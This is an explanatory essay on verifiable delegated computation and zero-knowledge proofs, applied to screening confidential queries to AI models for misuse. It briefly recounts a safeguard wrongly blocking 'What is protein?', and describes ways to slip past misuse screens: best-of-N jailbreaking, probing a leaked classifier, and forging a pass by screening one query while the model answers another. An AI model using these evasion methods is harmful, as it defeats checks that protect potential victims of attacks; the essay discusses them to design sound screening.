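# Verifiable delegated computation and the screening of confidential AI queries for misuse

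## The screening problem and the tools proposed for it

Verifiable delegated computation is a branch of cryptography that lets a client with little computing power give a problem to a powerful server it does not trust, then check the answer with less work than solving the problem would take. Many of its protocols also hide the problem from the server. Companies that serve AI models now face a related difficulty. They want to know that the queries they answer do not help anyone carry out an attack, but many of their customers want nobody at the company to read those queries. Protocols for delegated computation seem like a natural place to look for a solution.

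Suppose a bank's security team finds a flaw in the bank's own payment software. The team pastes the code into a query and asks a frontier model (one of the most capable available) whether an intruder could exploit the flaw, and how. The model runs on machines that the bank rents by the request and does not control. The query is highly confidential because it describes an unrepaired flaw in a live payment system, but it also closely resembles what a criminal would type. The company running the machines wants to confirm that it is not assisting a cyberattack, ideally without seeing the code. It faces the same problem when a hospital laboratory asks about a pathogen, except that the risk is assisting the development of a biological weapon.

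Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models for which it kept their traffic for 30 days. The company had consulted a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Some customers hold privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them.

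### Who hides what from whom

The problem involves a user, a host and a developer. The user, here the bank, sends the query and wants it kept confidential. The host runs the model on its machines. The developer trained the model and keeps its weights secret. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on protected hardware for AI, calls these three roles data owner, service provider and model owner. In the paper, the user wants to hide prompts and responses from the other two, and the developer wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The host wants to be able to assure them both that it can see none of this.

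If the bank buys access directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, the host and the developer are in effect the same company. They are separate companies when the bank goes through a cloud marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to many developers' models. According to *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the developer delivers its software and Amazon copies it into accounts that Amazon's staff run and the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore cannot see prompts, responses or logs. This is good for the bank's privacy, but it means that the developer, which usually knows most about what its model could do if misused, cannot see how people use it.

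A screen is any procedure that decides whether to serve, refuse or flag a query. Its output, the verdict, can be as small as one bit. Whoever builds the screen also has reason to keep its workings secret, because an attacker with a copy could privately try different phrasings until one got through.

The usual answer to the user's worry is a promise of zero data retention (ZDR), which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines as not keeping prompts or responses after a request has been processed. The bank will want more than a stated policy, because it cannot check whether the host keeps this promise, and someone with access to an honest host's systems could still steal data. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reported on a test for such theft by the security company Dragos. Dragos planted fake secrets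 in prompts and watched for anyone who used them, as Miller (2026) describes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. The reseller OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many different hosts, then dropped three of those hosts. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (individual model offerings), some of them only as a precaution.

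### How hosts screen today

In ordinary screening, a classifier, usually a smaller AI model trained to recognise dangerous requests, reads the prompt, the response or both in plain text and blocks what looks unsafe. Anthropic found that a classifier that read the whole exchange cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) by more than half in tests with human attackers, but raised computing costs by 50%. To reduce those costs, Anthropic used a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first classifier can tolerate more false alarms because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

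Human review can follow automated screening. In its account of biological risks, OpenAI says that a blocked response triggers automated review, then human review when needed, and that the account may be suspended. On a marketplace, the host handles review and enforcement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated detection by Amazon and, for certain models, possible review of flagged traffic by Amazon's staff. Amazon may ask the customer for an explanation, and may cut off a customer that breaks the rules or fails to reply.

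These screening tools need some retained logs to work well, because misuse can be hard to detect from a single query. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one succeeds. Each variation may look harmless on its own. An espionage campaign spread over many accounts is even harder to detect one message at a time. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the 30-day retention rule that the banks disliked, though it has since offered eligible customers a way to avoid the rule.

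So the protection that hosts offer against misuse today depends on a machine, and occasionally a person, having access to the text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that encryption and protected hardware can improve both safety and privacy, and rejects the common view that safety requires giving up privacy. Cryptography will not solve every problem, and Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among those still unsolved.

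### The tools

A commitment binds the user to a query without revealing it to the host. The user combines the query *q* with a long random number *r* and applies a hash function, which turns any text into a short string and is infeasible to reverse. The user then sends the host the result, *c* = H(*q*, *r*). The host cannot recover *q* from *c*, and without knowing *r* it cannot test guesses at likely queries. The user cannot later claim to have committed to a different query, because finding a second input with the same hash is also infeasible.

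A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The bank could combine one with a commitment by proving "I know a *q* and an *r* that hash to *c*, and this program outputs 'accept' when run on *q*." The bank's software would rewrite the program as a very long list of arithmetic equations, then prove that the bank knows values satisfying all of them, without revealing the values. The most important property for the host is soundness, which means that a cheat has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

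Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows computation on data that stays encrypted. The user encrypts *q* and keeps the key. The host applies some function F to the encrypted text and obtains an encryption of F(*q*), which only the user can decrypt, so the host sees neither the question nor the answer. FHE by itself does not prove that the host computed the right F, so a user who wants that assurance also needs a proof. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that FHE was not yet mature enough for the scale and performance that AI models require.

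In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties each supply a secret input and exchange messages to compute an agreed function, learning nothing beyond its value. A common method splits every secret number *x* into two random-looking shares that add up to *x* and gives one to each of two parties. Either share alone reveals nothing about *x*. The parties can add two secret numbers by each adding the shares they hold, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a large AI model involves a great many multiplications. For screening, the bank would supply its query, the developer would supply the classifier's weights, and the host would learn the verdict.

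A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on a chip, whereas the other tools rely on mathematics. The processor isolates a region of memory so that even the machine's operating system cannot read it, and disables the debugging features that would let an operator watch a program run. The query enters this region encrypted, and the software inside decrypts it, so an ordinary classifier or model can read it as plain text.

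The user still needs to know what software is inside, which attestation can establish. The hardware fingerprints the code as it loads and signs the fingerprints with a secret key. The bank compares those fingerprints with the ones it expects before it sends anything, and Miller notes that outside auditors can check the same certificates afterwards. This works only if the signing key has not leaked and the chip measures the code accurately. Even then, attestation only identifies the code and does not show that it is safe. A program that copies every prompt to an outside disk can have a valid attestation, so somebody has to read the code to find out what it does.

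### Five requirements

A scheme for screening hidden queries has to meet five requirements, and most proposals are strong on some and weak on others.

1. The host learns only the verdict. One bit is the minimum, and real designs give away somewhat more. In the one that OpenAI previewed in August 2026, the company receives the category and severity of an alert and none of the text. Even one bit is safe only if the user knows what the screen tests for. A host free to choose the screen in secret could have it return "flag" whenever a query mentions a certain merger, and would learn about the merger.

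2. The query screened is the query served. Otherwise the bank, or someone with the bank's password, could obtain a pass for a question about soup and then send a different question to the model. The "query" here has to include everything that the model reads, so earlier messages and attached files count. If the screen also judges the response, the scheme must tie that down as well.

3. A user cannot forge a pass. This is where screening parts company with classical delegated computation, in which the client is the honest party and the server is the suspect. Here the host has to guard against the user, and the user against the host. A classifier that runs on the user's own computer and reports "accept" is worth nothing to the host unless a proof or trustworthy hardware stands behind the report. The guarantee also has to survive a determined user who tries a million times.

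4. The verdict tracks real misuse. No amount of cryptography helps with this one, because a flawless proof about a poor classifier is still a proof about a poor classifier. The requirement also pulls against the first. The patterns that matter most may run across weeks of traffic, so a good screen may need a memory, and that memory is precisely the store of old queries that the bank does not want anybody to hold.

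5. The cost is bearable at the scale of a public service. OpenRouter alone handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day by Miller's figure (a token is a word or piece of a word), which comes to nearly 290 million every second. Against volumes like that, Anthropic thought a 50% surcharge for better screening worth engineering away. A method that multiplied the work by 1,000 would turn a one-second answer into a wait of about 17 minutes, on hardware that is already expensive.

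### "Accepted" and "benign"

Loosely put, the host wants to confirm that a hidden query is harmless. That goal combines two separate claims, and the tools above apply to them very differently.

Here S is a classifier, fixed in advance, that returns "accept" or "reject". One statement is that S(*q*) = accept, where *q* is the text that is sealed in the commitment *c* and that the model answered. Anyone who has the program S and the string *q* can check this by running S on *q*, so it is the kind of fact that a zero-knowledge proof can establish for a host that does not have *q*.

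The other statement is that *q* is benign, meaning that an answer to it will not help anyone do serious harm. No program defines this property. If an intruder steals the bank's payment code and sends the same query to the same model, S gives the same output, even though the intruder wants to rob the bank rather than protect it. Knowing which account sent the query helps only partly, since Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials of enterprise customers. Classifiers also make mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that when Claude Fable 5 was new, the question "What is protein?" set off its safeguards, though the model later answered it normally. A proof that the classifier had rejected that question would have been valid even though the rejection was a mistake.

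Stated precisely, the question therefore has two parts. The first is whether a host that never reads *q* can become justifiably certain that S(*q*) = accept for the query it serves, with acceptable overhead and without learning anything else. If it can, the second is how much this reduces the probability that the query is part of an attack.

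## How a weak client hides a problem and checks the answer

Volunteer computing gave researchers a practical reason to study delegated computation. Projects such as SETI@home, which looked for alien signals in radio-telescope data, split a huge computation into small pieces and sent them to home computers. Some volunteers altered the software so that it returned plausible results without doing the work. Parno's doctoral dissertation, *Trust Extension as a Mechanism for Secure Code Execution on Commodity Computers*, reports that people cheated even when the only reward was a higher public ranking. Many projects responded by sending each piece to several volunteers and comparing the results, which multiplies the work and offers little protection if the volunteers collude. A company that rents out computers has a stronger motive to cheat, because it saves money whenever a customer accepts a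 wrong answer that took less work to produce.

Since the 1980s, theorists had mostly worked separately on hiding the client's problem from the server and on letting the server prove that its answer was right. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009), which appeared at the CRYPTO conference in 2010, did both at once. It formally defined verifiable computation and gave a scheme that works for any function F.

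### The definition

A verifiable computation scheme consists of four algorithms. The client runs three of them and the server runs one.

1. Key generation takes the function F and a security parameter λ, a number such as 128 that sets how hard the scheme is to break. It produces a public key, which encodes F for the server, and a secret key, which the client keeps.
2. Problem generation uses the secret key to turn an input *x* into two values. The client sends the encoded input σ to the server and keeps a decoding secret τ.
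3. Compute is the server's step. It takes the public key and σ, and produces an encoded answer.
4. Verify uses the secret key and τ to decode that answer. It outputs either a value *y* or a rejection.

Correctness means that if both parties follow the protocol, Verify outputs F(*x*).

Soundness is defined by a game in which an attacker plays the server. The attacker sees the public key and chooses inputs one at a time, seeing each one's encoding before choosing the next. It then picks one of those inputs, *x*, and submits an answer. The attacker wins if Verify accepts a value other than F(*x*). A scheme is sound if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power (formally, polynomial in λ) wins with negligible probability.

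A separate game defines input privacy. The attacker names two inputs, the client encodes one of them at random, and the attacker has to guess which. The attacker may also ask for encodings of any inputs, including the same two. The scheme is private if the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most negligibly above 1/2. Parno points out that the encoding therefore has to be randomized, since otherwise the attacker could request encodings of both inputs and see which one matches the client's.

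For the scheme to be efficient, problem generation and verification together must take much less time than computing F(*x*). Key generation doesn't count toward this time because the client does it only once for many inputs. It may even happen elsewhere, as in Parno's example of a military device that a trusted server loads inside the base before a soldier takes it into the field.

Some functions satisfy the efficiency condition without any cryptography. Checking that a list is sorted takes less time than sorting it, and multiplying two factors is much easier than finding them. But if the client asks only whether a number has a factor in a certain range, the server's "no" gives it nothing to check, and neither does a screen's one-word verdict.

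### An example with numbers below 101

A simple function shows how a client can both hide its input and check the answer. The function F multiplies a pair of numbers by a fixed public matrix, W = [[1, 2], [4, 7]]. Most of a language model's computing time goes to much larger multiplications of this sort. The client wants *x*W for its secret input *x* = (3, 5). All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means each result is its remainder after division by 101, so 100 + 3 = 2.

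The client picks a random mask *r* = (40, 60) and computes *r*W = (78, 96) before it needs the answer. The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The client adds the mask to its secret and sends *x* + *r* = (43, 65).
2. The server multiplies what it received by W. The first entry is 43·1 + 65·4 = 303, which leaves remainder 0, and the second is 43·2 + 65·7 = 541, which leaves 36. It returns (0, 36).
3. The client subtracts *r*W, obtaining (0 − 78, 36 − 96) = (23, 41).

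This is correct, since 3·1 + 5·4 = 23 and 3·2 + 5·7 = 41. The method works because (*x* + *r*)W = *x*W + *r*W, so the client can subtract *r*W from the result to get *x*W. *InstaHide* (2020), a paper on private machine learning, describes two ways for the client to obtain *r*W. The client can know it beforehand, as here, or ask a second server for it.

To guard against a wrong answer, the client can use Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. The client picks another random pair, *s* = (2, 3), keeps it secret, and computes W*s* = (8, 29) in advance. When the answer (0, 36) arrives, the client combines it with *s* and gets 0·2 + 36·3 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. It also combines the query it sent with W*s* and gets 43·8 + 65·29 = 2,229, which is also 7 modulo 101. If the server multiplied correctly, the two results must match, because both equal (*x* + *r*)W*s*.

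If the server returns (0, 37) instead, the left side becomes 10 and the client rejects the answer. A few wrong answers pass the check, such as (3, 34), which also gives 7 with this *s*. But the server does not know *s*, and exactly 101 of the 10,201 possible choices of *s* let any given wrong answer pass, so the chance of missing an error with a random *s* is 1 in 101. Two independent checks reduce the chance to 1 in 10,201, and a larger prime than 101 reduces it much further.

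The check saves a lot of work when the matrix is large. Multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix takes 100 million multiplications, while the check takes 20,000 once the client has W*s*. Computing *r*W for the mask takes as much work as computing *x*W, so the client only moves that work to a time when it is less busy. The client also needs a new mask for each query, because if it used *r* twice, the server could subtract one message from the other and learn the difference between the two secrets.

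### Why the server cannot judge a masked query

Suppose the server receives (43, 65) and has to check whether *x* is on a list of dangerous inputs. If the secret were (0, 0), the mask would have been (43, 65), and if the secret were (100, 7), the mask would have been (44, 58). Each of the 10,201 possible secrets fits the message with exactly one mask, and the client was equally likely to choose any of those masks. The message therefore gives the server no information about *x*.

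This makes it impossible to screen queries usefully from the message alone. Whatever *x* is, *x* + *r* is equally likely to be any of the 10,201 pairs. A rule that flags 5% of the possible messages will flag dangerous and harmless inputs equally often, 5% of the time, which is no better than flagging queries at random. A better classifier or a faster computer would not help, because the message contains no information about *x*.

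Encryption schemes such as FHE hide the input less absolutely, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could break them. But the definition of input privacy implies that a realistic host still cannot screen encoded queries noticeably better than chance. If the two inputs in the privacy game are a harmless query and a dangerous one, a host with an efficient screen that did so could win the game, and the scheme would not be private. Under FHE the host can still run a classifier on the encrypted query, but only the client can decrypt the result.

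To reach a verdict on a hidden query, the host therefore needs an added channel that reveals something about *x*. The user might supply a proof about the query, release a key that decrypts only the verdict, or send the text to hardware that can read it. The host can also use facts that the encoding does not hide, such as the sending account and the query's length, but these are a poor substitute for the text.

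### Hiding an arbitrary computation

The masking trick depends on F being linear, meaning that F(*x* + *r*) = F(*x*) + F(*r*), and most programs are not linear. To handle any F, Gennaro and colleagues combined FHE with garbled circuits, a technique Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s to let two parties compute on private inputs.

The client first writes F as a circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND and OR connected by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. For each wire, it picks two random λ-bit strings, called labels, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Only the client knows which is which.

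For every gate, the client then prepares four encrypted entries, one for each combination of input bits. In an AND gate with input wires *a* and *b*, the entry for *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 contains the output label for 0, because 1 AND 0 is 0. The client encrypts this output label twice, using the label for *b* = 0 and then the label for *a* = 1 as keys. It shuffles the four entries so that their order reveals nothing. The entries for all the gates form the public key, and the labels form the secret key.

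To have the server evaluate F on a single input, the client could send it one label for each input bit. With one label for each of a gate's two input wires, the server can open exactly one of the four entries. That entry gives it an output label, which it uses as a key at the next gate without learning whether the label stands for 0 or 1. At the end of the circuit, the server returns the final labels, and the client looks up which bits they stand for.

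This procedure also lets the client check the answer. To make the client accept a 1 where the correct output is 0, the server would have to send that output wire's label for 1, which is not in any entry the server can open. With λ = 128, the chance of guessing that label is about 3 in 10³⁹.

However, the client can use the garbled circuit only once. After the server has the output labels for F(*x*), it can send those same labels when the client asks for F(*x′*), and the client will accept them. Making a new garbled circuit for every input would take as much work as computing F.

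FHE makes the circuit reusable by keeping the labels encrypted, so the server never sees one it could reuse. For each input, the client creates a new pair of FHE keys, encrypts the input labels and sends them to the server. The server encrypts the gate entries under the same public key and evaluates the circuit as before, but on encrypted data. It can no longer see which of a gate's four entries opens correctly, so it tries all four. For each entry, it computes an encrypted 1 if the entry opened and an encrypted 0 if it did not, multiplies this by the result of the attempted decryption, and adds the four products. Three of the products encrypt zero, so the sum is an encryption of the correct output label. The client decrypts the final labels and looks them up.

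For a circuit with |C| gates, *n* input bits and *m* output bits, the client's preparation takes work proportional to |C|. Each query then takes the client work proportional to *n* + *m*, however large the circuit is. The server's work is proportional to |C|, though each gate takes far more work under FHE than in an ordinary computation. Parno notes that the same garbled circuit can go to many servers, which suits volunteer projects, and that privacy requires no additional work because the scheme needs the encryption anyway.

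The security proof converts a successful attack on the reusable scheme into an attack on the single-use one. The converted attack involves guessing which of the original attacker's ℓ queries the attacker will cheat on, and replacing the labels in all the other queries with encryptions of random strings. The attacker could notice the change only by breaking the FHE. So if the original attack succeeds with probability ε, the converted one succeeds with probability about ε/ℓ.

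This argument had a gap. Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway (2012), in *Adaptively Secure Garbling with Applications to One-Time Programs and Secure Outsourcing*, observed that standard garbled circuits are secure only if the choice of input does not depend on the garbled circuit. In the soundness game, however, the attacker sees the garbled circuit before choosing the inputs. Choi, Katz and colleagues, in *Multi-Client Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation*, consider the gap hard to close from standard assumptions. They suggest either assuming that Yao's construction is secure even when the inputs depend on the garbled circuit, or settling for a proof that covers only inputs chosen in advance. Neither paper's objection is an attack on the scheme.

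*Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) avoids garbled circuits. It starts with a spot check, in which the client sends its real input and a test input whose answer it already knows, in random order, and accepts the real answer only if the test answer is correct. Fully homomorphic encryption makes the two inputs look alike, so a server that falsifies one answer has a 1/2 chance of picking the test. The client can lower the server's chance of cheating undetected by sending several encryptions of the real input and several tests. With ten of each shuffled together, the server would have to pick out exactly the ten encryptions of the real input, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756. A further layer of encryption lets the client reuse its tests. Hiding the inputs helps the client check the answer because a server that cannot tell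 real inputs from tests cannot choose to falsify only the real answers.

### When the server learns that an answer failed

Schemes in which the client holds reusable secrets all have a weakness, which appears even in the example modulo 101. Suppose the client keeps using *s* = (2, 3) and the server learns each time whether the client accepted. The server can add an error to each answer. An error passes the check only if it is a multiple of (3, −2), and there are only 102 errors to try if multiples of the same error count as one. After at most 102 attempts, the server finds an error that passes and can use it to falsify later answers.

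Parno describes the corresponding attack on the 2010 scheme. The server computes the answer honestly, then uses one encrypted bit of an input label to alter the answer before returning it. This flips a bit of an output label only if the hidden bit is 1. The server cannot see whether the output label changed, but the client can, so a rejection means that the hidden bit was 1, and an acceptance means that it was almost certainly 0. The server repeats this for each bit until it knows the labels, and can then produce answers that the client will accept without computing F.

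A similar trick leaks information about the inputs. The server picks a random yes-or-no property of the encrypted input labels and spoils the answer only if the property holds. A client that keeps asking the same question will then accept every time or reject every time, whereas the outcomes will tend to vary if the questions differ. The server thus learns whether the client is repeating a question, which the encryption was supposed to hide.

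A host that screens hidden queries would be in a similar position to this server, because it has to learn one bit computed from each query. If the host can tamper with the computation, it can make that bit depend on something other than whether the query passes the screen. A private screen therefore needs protection against tampering by the host as well as against dishonest users.

Keeping acceptances and rejections secret would prevent the attack, but this is difficult in practice because a client that refuses to pay, or sends the same problem again, reveals the result. Parno proves that the scheme remains secure if the client stops using a garbled circuit after the first malformed answer and makes a new one. He could not prove that the client can safely reuse a circuit after a few rejections, although this seems likely because each rejection reveals only about one bit. A project could also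 delay the results, for example by making a new garbled circuit every morning and telling its workers in the evening which answers had failed.

Making a new circuit takes a lot of computation, so a dishonest server could force a lot of work on the client just by failing often. One of the schemes by Chung and colleagues reduces this work by having a server do most of the preparation in a four-message exchange. The client can then start again after a rejection and doesn't need to keep the rejection secret. *Efficiently Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data* (Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro, 2014) strengthens the security definition by letting the attacker learn whether the client accepted. It gives a scheme for arbitrary computations that meets this definition, and much more efficient schemes for particular functions, including linear combinations and quadratic polynomials.

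### Checking without hiding

A client that does not mind the server seeing its input can check a large class of computations without FHE. *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, describes how to do this with an interactive proof, in which the client asks the server a series of random questions. In earlier theory the prover often had unlimited computing power, but here an ordinary server can be the prover.

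The client and server agree on a layered circuit for F, and the server states the output. The client asks a few rounds of random questions to reduce this claim about the top layer to a claim about the layer below. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches a claim about the input, which it can check itself. If the original claim was false, the claim about the input would be true only if the server got lucky with the random questions.

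The main theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers a circuit with S gates and depth *d*, the number of steps it would take if all the gates in a layer worked at once. The circuit must follow a regular pattern so that the client doesn't have to read a description of every gate. The server's work is polynomial in S. The client's work is the input length times a polynomial in *d* and log S, which is much less than running the circuit if it is wide and shallow, but little or no less if it is a long chain of steps. A false claim passes the check with probability at most 1/2, and 40 repetitions reduce this to less than one in a trillion.

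The guarantee holds even if the server has unlimited computing power. The client can also make its rejections public, because its questions are random numbers and it has no long-term secret for the server to work out. According to Chung and colleagues, Joe Kilian in 1992 and Silvio Micali in 1994 had avoided the restriction to shallow circuits by accepting a weaker guarantee, under which a false proof may exist but is infeasible to find.

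In the proof of Goldwasser and colleagues, the server works on *x* in plain form. A bank could use this kind of proof to check that the host had run the promised model, and researchers have adapted some of the same techniques for language models. But the host would still read the bank's query, so the proof would not solve the bank's original problem of keeping the query confidential.

### Two servers that do not collude

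The client can avoid both FHE and this loss of privacy if it has two servers that do not talk to each other. In the example modulo 101, it could send *x* + *r* to one and *r* to the other, then subtract the answers. As with the shares in MPC, neither message reveals anything about *x* unless the servers combine them.

In *How To Securely Outsource Cryptographic Computations* (2005), Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya used two helpers for modular exponentiation. This operation raises a number *u* to a power *a* and takes the remainder after division by a prime. Public-key cryptography relies heavily on it, but it required too much computation for devices such as RFID tags, the tiny chips in access cards and shop labels.

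The device splits the problem so that each helper receives random-looking pieces. It hides the base *u* by writing it as a product *w*·*f*·*h* and the exponent *a* by writing it as a sum *d* + *e*. One helper computes *w* to the power *d*, the other computes *w* to the power *e*, and each raises one of the remaining factors to another disguised exponent. The device then multiplies the results together with a correction it prepared earlier. If the helpers shared their pieces, they could add *d* and *e* to recover *a*, and multiply the factors to recover *u*.

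Each helper also gets two test questions with known answers, mixed at random with its two real ones. A helper that gives a wrong answer has a 1/2 chance of being caught, which the two researchers considered enough because software that often failed would soon lose its customers. The usual method takes about 1.5*n* multiplications for an *n*-bit exponent, or roughly 1,500 for 1,024 bits. With a stored table of random values, the device needs only nine multiplications. The guarantee requires that at most one helper misbehaves on more than a negligible share of inputs, and that the helpers cannot communicate once the work begins.

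Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya were concerned that a software maker might sabotage a competitor by selling an encryption program that works perfectly except when it recognises the competitor's public key. Hiding the input prevents this because the program cannot recognise the key. But hiding the input is just as effective at stopping a host from screening queries, because screening also depends on singling out certain inputs.

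Later work extended the idea beyond exponentiation. *Achieving Privacy in Verifiable Computation with Multiple Servers* presents protocols for two or more servers that need neither FHE nor a computationally heavy preparation stage. To use this approach with a frontier model, a bank would need two hosts it trusted not to collude, and the developer would have to let both run the model.

### The limits of perfect hiding from one server

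With a single server, the client can still hide some hard problems perfectly. One is the discrete logarithm, the reverse of modular exponentiation. Suppose the client wants to know which power of 2 gives 14 modulo 101. It picks a random exponent, say 5, multiplies 14 by 2⁵ modulo 101 and sends the result, 44. The server answers that 44 is 2¹⁵, and the client subtracts 5 to get 10. The server learns nothing about the original problem, since the client was equally likely to send any number from 1 to 100.

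*On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, 1989) examines which functions a client with limited computing power can evaluate with a server's help without revealing more about its input than it must. The client wants *f*(*x*) and can consult an "oracle", a server that returns *f*(*y*) for any *y* it receives. The client trusts the server to answer correctly, so the paper deals only with hiding *x*.

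Their main result concerns NP-hard functions, which are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a timetable with no clashes. If *f* is NP-hard, no polynomial-time client can use one such server to compute *f*(*x*) while hiding everything about *x* except its length, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses at its third level. The polynomial hierarchy is an infinite sequence of problem classes that begins with P and NP. Each level allows questions with one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". A collapse at the third level would mean that the higher levels contain nothing new, and most complexity theorists believe there is no such collapse.

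*Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), an online edition of a thesis by Donald Beaver, adds a result that needs no such assumption. A yes-or-no function chosen by flipping a coin for every possible input has, with probability 1, no perfect hiding scheme with one server. This is because any function with such a scheme has a relatively short description, and a random table of answers almost never does. The result has little bearing on practice, since every function that a program can compute also has a short description.

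The theorem about NP-hard functions does not rule out the schemes described earlier. More is possible with several servers, and *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) reports positive results, including in a setting where the servers may agree on a strategy before the protocol starts. The theorem also concerns perfect hiding, where even a server with unlimited computing power learns nothing. It does not apply to FHE, which hides the input only from servers with realistic computing power. The theorem does not rule out hiding a query to a language model either, because running the model takes polynomial time and is not believed to be NP-hard. The simpler argument about masks shows why the host cannot judge a hidden query, and it needs no assumptions about complexity.

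### A fixed function and a client who wants the right answer

In all of these protocols, F is fixed before the client sends its query. The client in the 2010 scheme builds the garbled circuit from F, and the client in the matrix example computes W*s* from W. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, both parties agree on a circuit, and Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya deal with one specific operation. So each *x* has one right answer before anyone computes it, and any other answer is wrong.

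The client also wants the right answer, as a bank would when having its code analyzed. The client holds the secret key and runs Verify. None of the protocols guards against a client that lies about the outcome, because it would deceive only itself.

Screening can meet the first condition if the host takes F to be a fixed classifier S. It cannot rely on the second, because an attacker wants S to return "accept" whatever the query contains. The user must therefore produce the proof, as the server does in delegated computation, and the host must check it, even though only the user knows the input.

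## Having the user prove that a hidden query passes the screen

Making a zero-knowledge proof about a program usually takes far more computation than running the program. A server has the hardware for this, but the user, who has to make the proof in this scheme, often does not.

Unlike in delegated computation, checking the proof does not have to be quick. The host could easily run the classifier S on the query, and needs a proof only because it has agreed not to read the query. It may therefore accept a proof that takes longer to check than S would take to run.

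We assume for now that the host is willing to serve any query that S accepts, and leave aside how well S recognises misuse.

### The statement and the protocol

The user has to prove the statement "I know a *q* and an *r* such that H(*q*, *r*) = *c* and S(*q*) = accept." The host knows *c* and S, but not *q* or *r*.

The words "I know" are essential because the host would learn nothing from a proof that a suitable pair merely exists. Hashes are short and the number of possible inputs is unlimited, so almost any *c* is the hash of some harmless query combined with some *r*. Proof systems for this purpose have a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that someone without a suitable pair has only a negligible chance of making a valid proof. Because the user cannot change a commitment later, that pair must be the one the user originally committed to.

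The protocol would run as follows.

1. The host publishes S as a list of equations, along with any parameters the proof system needs. The user downloads them once.
2. The user picks *r* and computes *c* = H(*q*, *r*).
3. The user's software runs S on *q*. If S rejects the query, the software stops, because it cannot make a valid proof.
4. If S accepts, the software records every intermediate value of the run and uses them to make a proof π.
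5. The user sends the host *c*, π and an encrypted copy of *q*.
6. The host checks π. If it is valid, the host passes the encrypted query to the model, which must run in a way that keeps the text hidden from the host.

Because of the third step, rejected queries stay on the user's computer and the host never learns of them. It therefore can't suspend an account after a series of suspicious attempts, as a host that screens plain text can.

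The equations are the main reason that proofs take so much work. *Zombie* (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, 2024) shows how to express the test "does *x* equal zero?", with *y* = 1 for yes and *y* = 0 for no. The prover has to supply an extra number W that satisfies both *y*·*x* = 0 and W·*x* = 1 − *y*. If *x* is not zero, the first equation holds only when *y* = 0, and the prover can satisfy the second by choosing W = 1/*x*. If *x* is zero, the second equation becomes 0 = 1 − *y*, so *y* has to be 1. A processor does this comparison in one step, while the proof needs two equations and an extra variable. The equations also can't express loops or choices directly, so the user's software has to write out every loop to its maximum length and include both branches of every "if".

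### Tying the proof to the query that the model reads

The protocol does not yet ensure that the model receives the same query that was screened, because nothing connects *c* to the encrypted text in the fifth step. A user could send a valid proof for a question about soup with an encrypted request for an exploit. To prevent this, the user must also prove, as part of the same statement, that the encrypted text *e* decrypts to the same *q* under the key that the model's machine will use.

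The part about the key matters because in many encryption schemes the same ciphertext can decrypt to different messages under different keys. In a toy scheme that adds a secret key to the message modulo 101, the ciphertext 50 decrypts to 30 under the key 20 and to 7 under the key 43. If the model's machine holds the key 43, a dishonest user can present 20 as the key, prove that message 30 is harmless, and have the model answer message 7.

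Real schemes add a tag that exposes tampering, but this does not always prevent the trick. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic. With the ciphers in TLS 1.3, a sender can construct one ciphertext that decrypts without error under two keys. Checking the decrypted text's format is not a reliable defence either, because other researchers had already built ciphertexts that decrypt to two different valid images.

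Grubbs and colleagues have the client prove that its key is the one the server has. When a TLS connection opens, the client picks a secret exponent *a* and sends the server *g*ᵃ, where *g* is a public number. Only one exponent fits that value, and together with the server's replies it determines the key. The client can therefore prove that it derived the key correctly from *a*. The full proof takes 7.5 million multiplication gates and 94 seconds on an eight-core cloud machine. But the server's replies include a checksum that depends on the right key material, and proving that the checksum matches takes 16.5 seconds. The client does this once per connection, then proves for each later message that it used the same key, which takes 1.4 or 4.4 seconds for 255 bytes, depending on the cipher.

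Grubbs and colleagues wanted a system that worked with existing web servers, so they had to prove statements about ciphers and hash functions that are awkward to express as equations. An AI company that designs its own interface could avoid much of this work by choosing an encryption scheme that ties each ciphertext to one message, and a hash function made for proofs.

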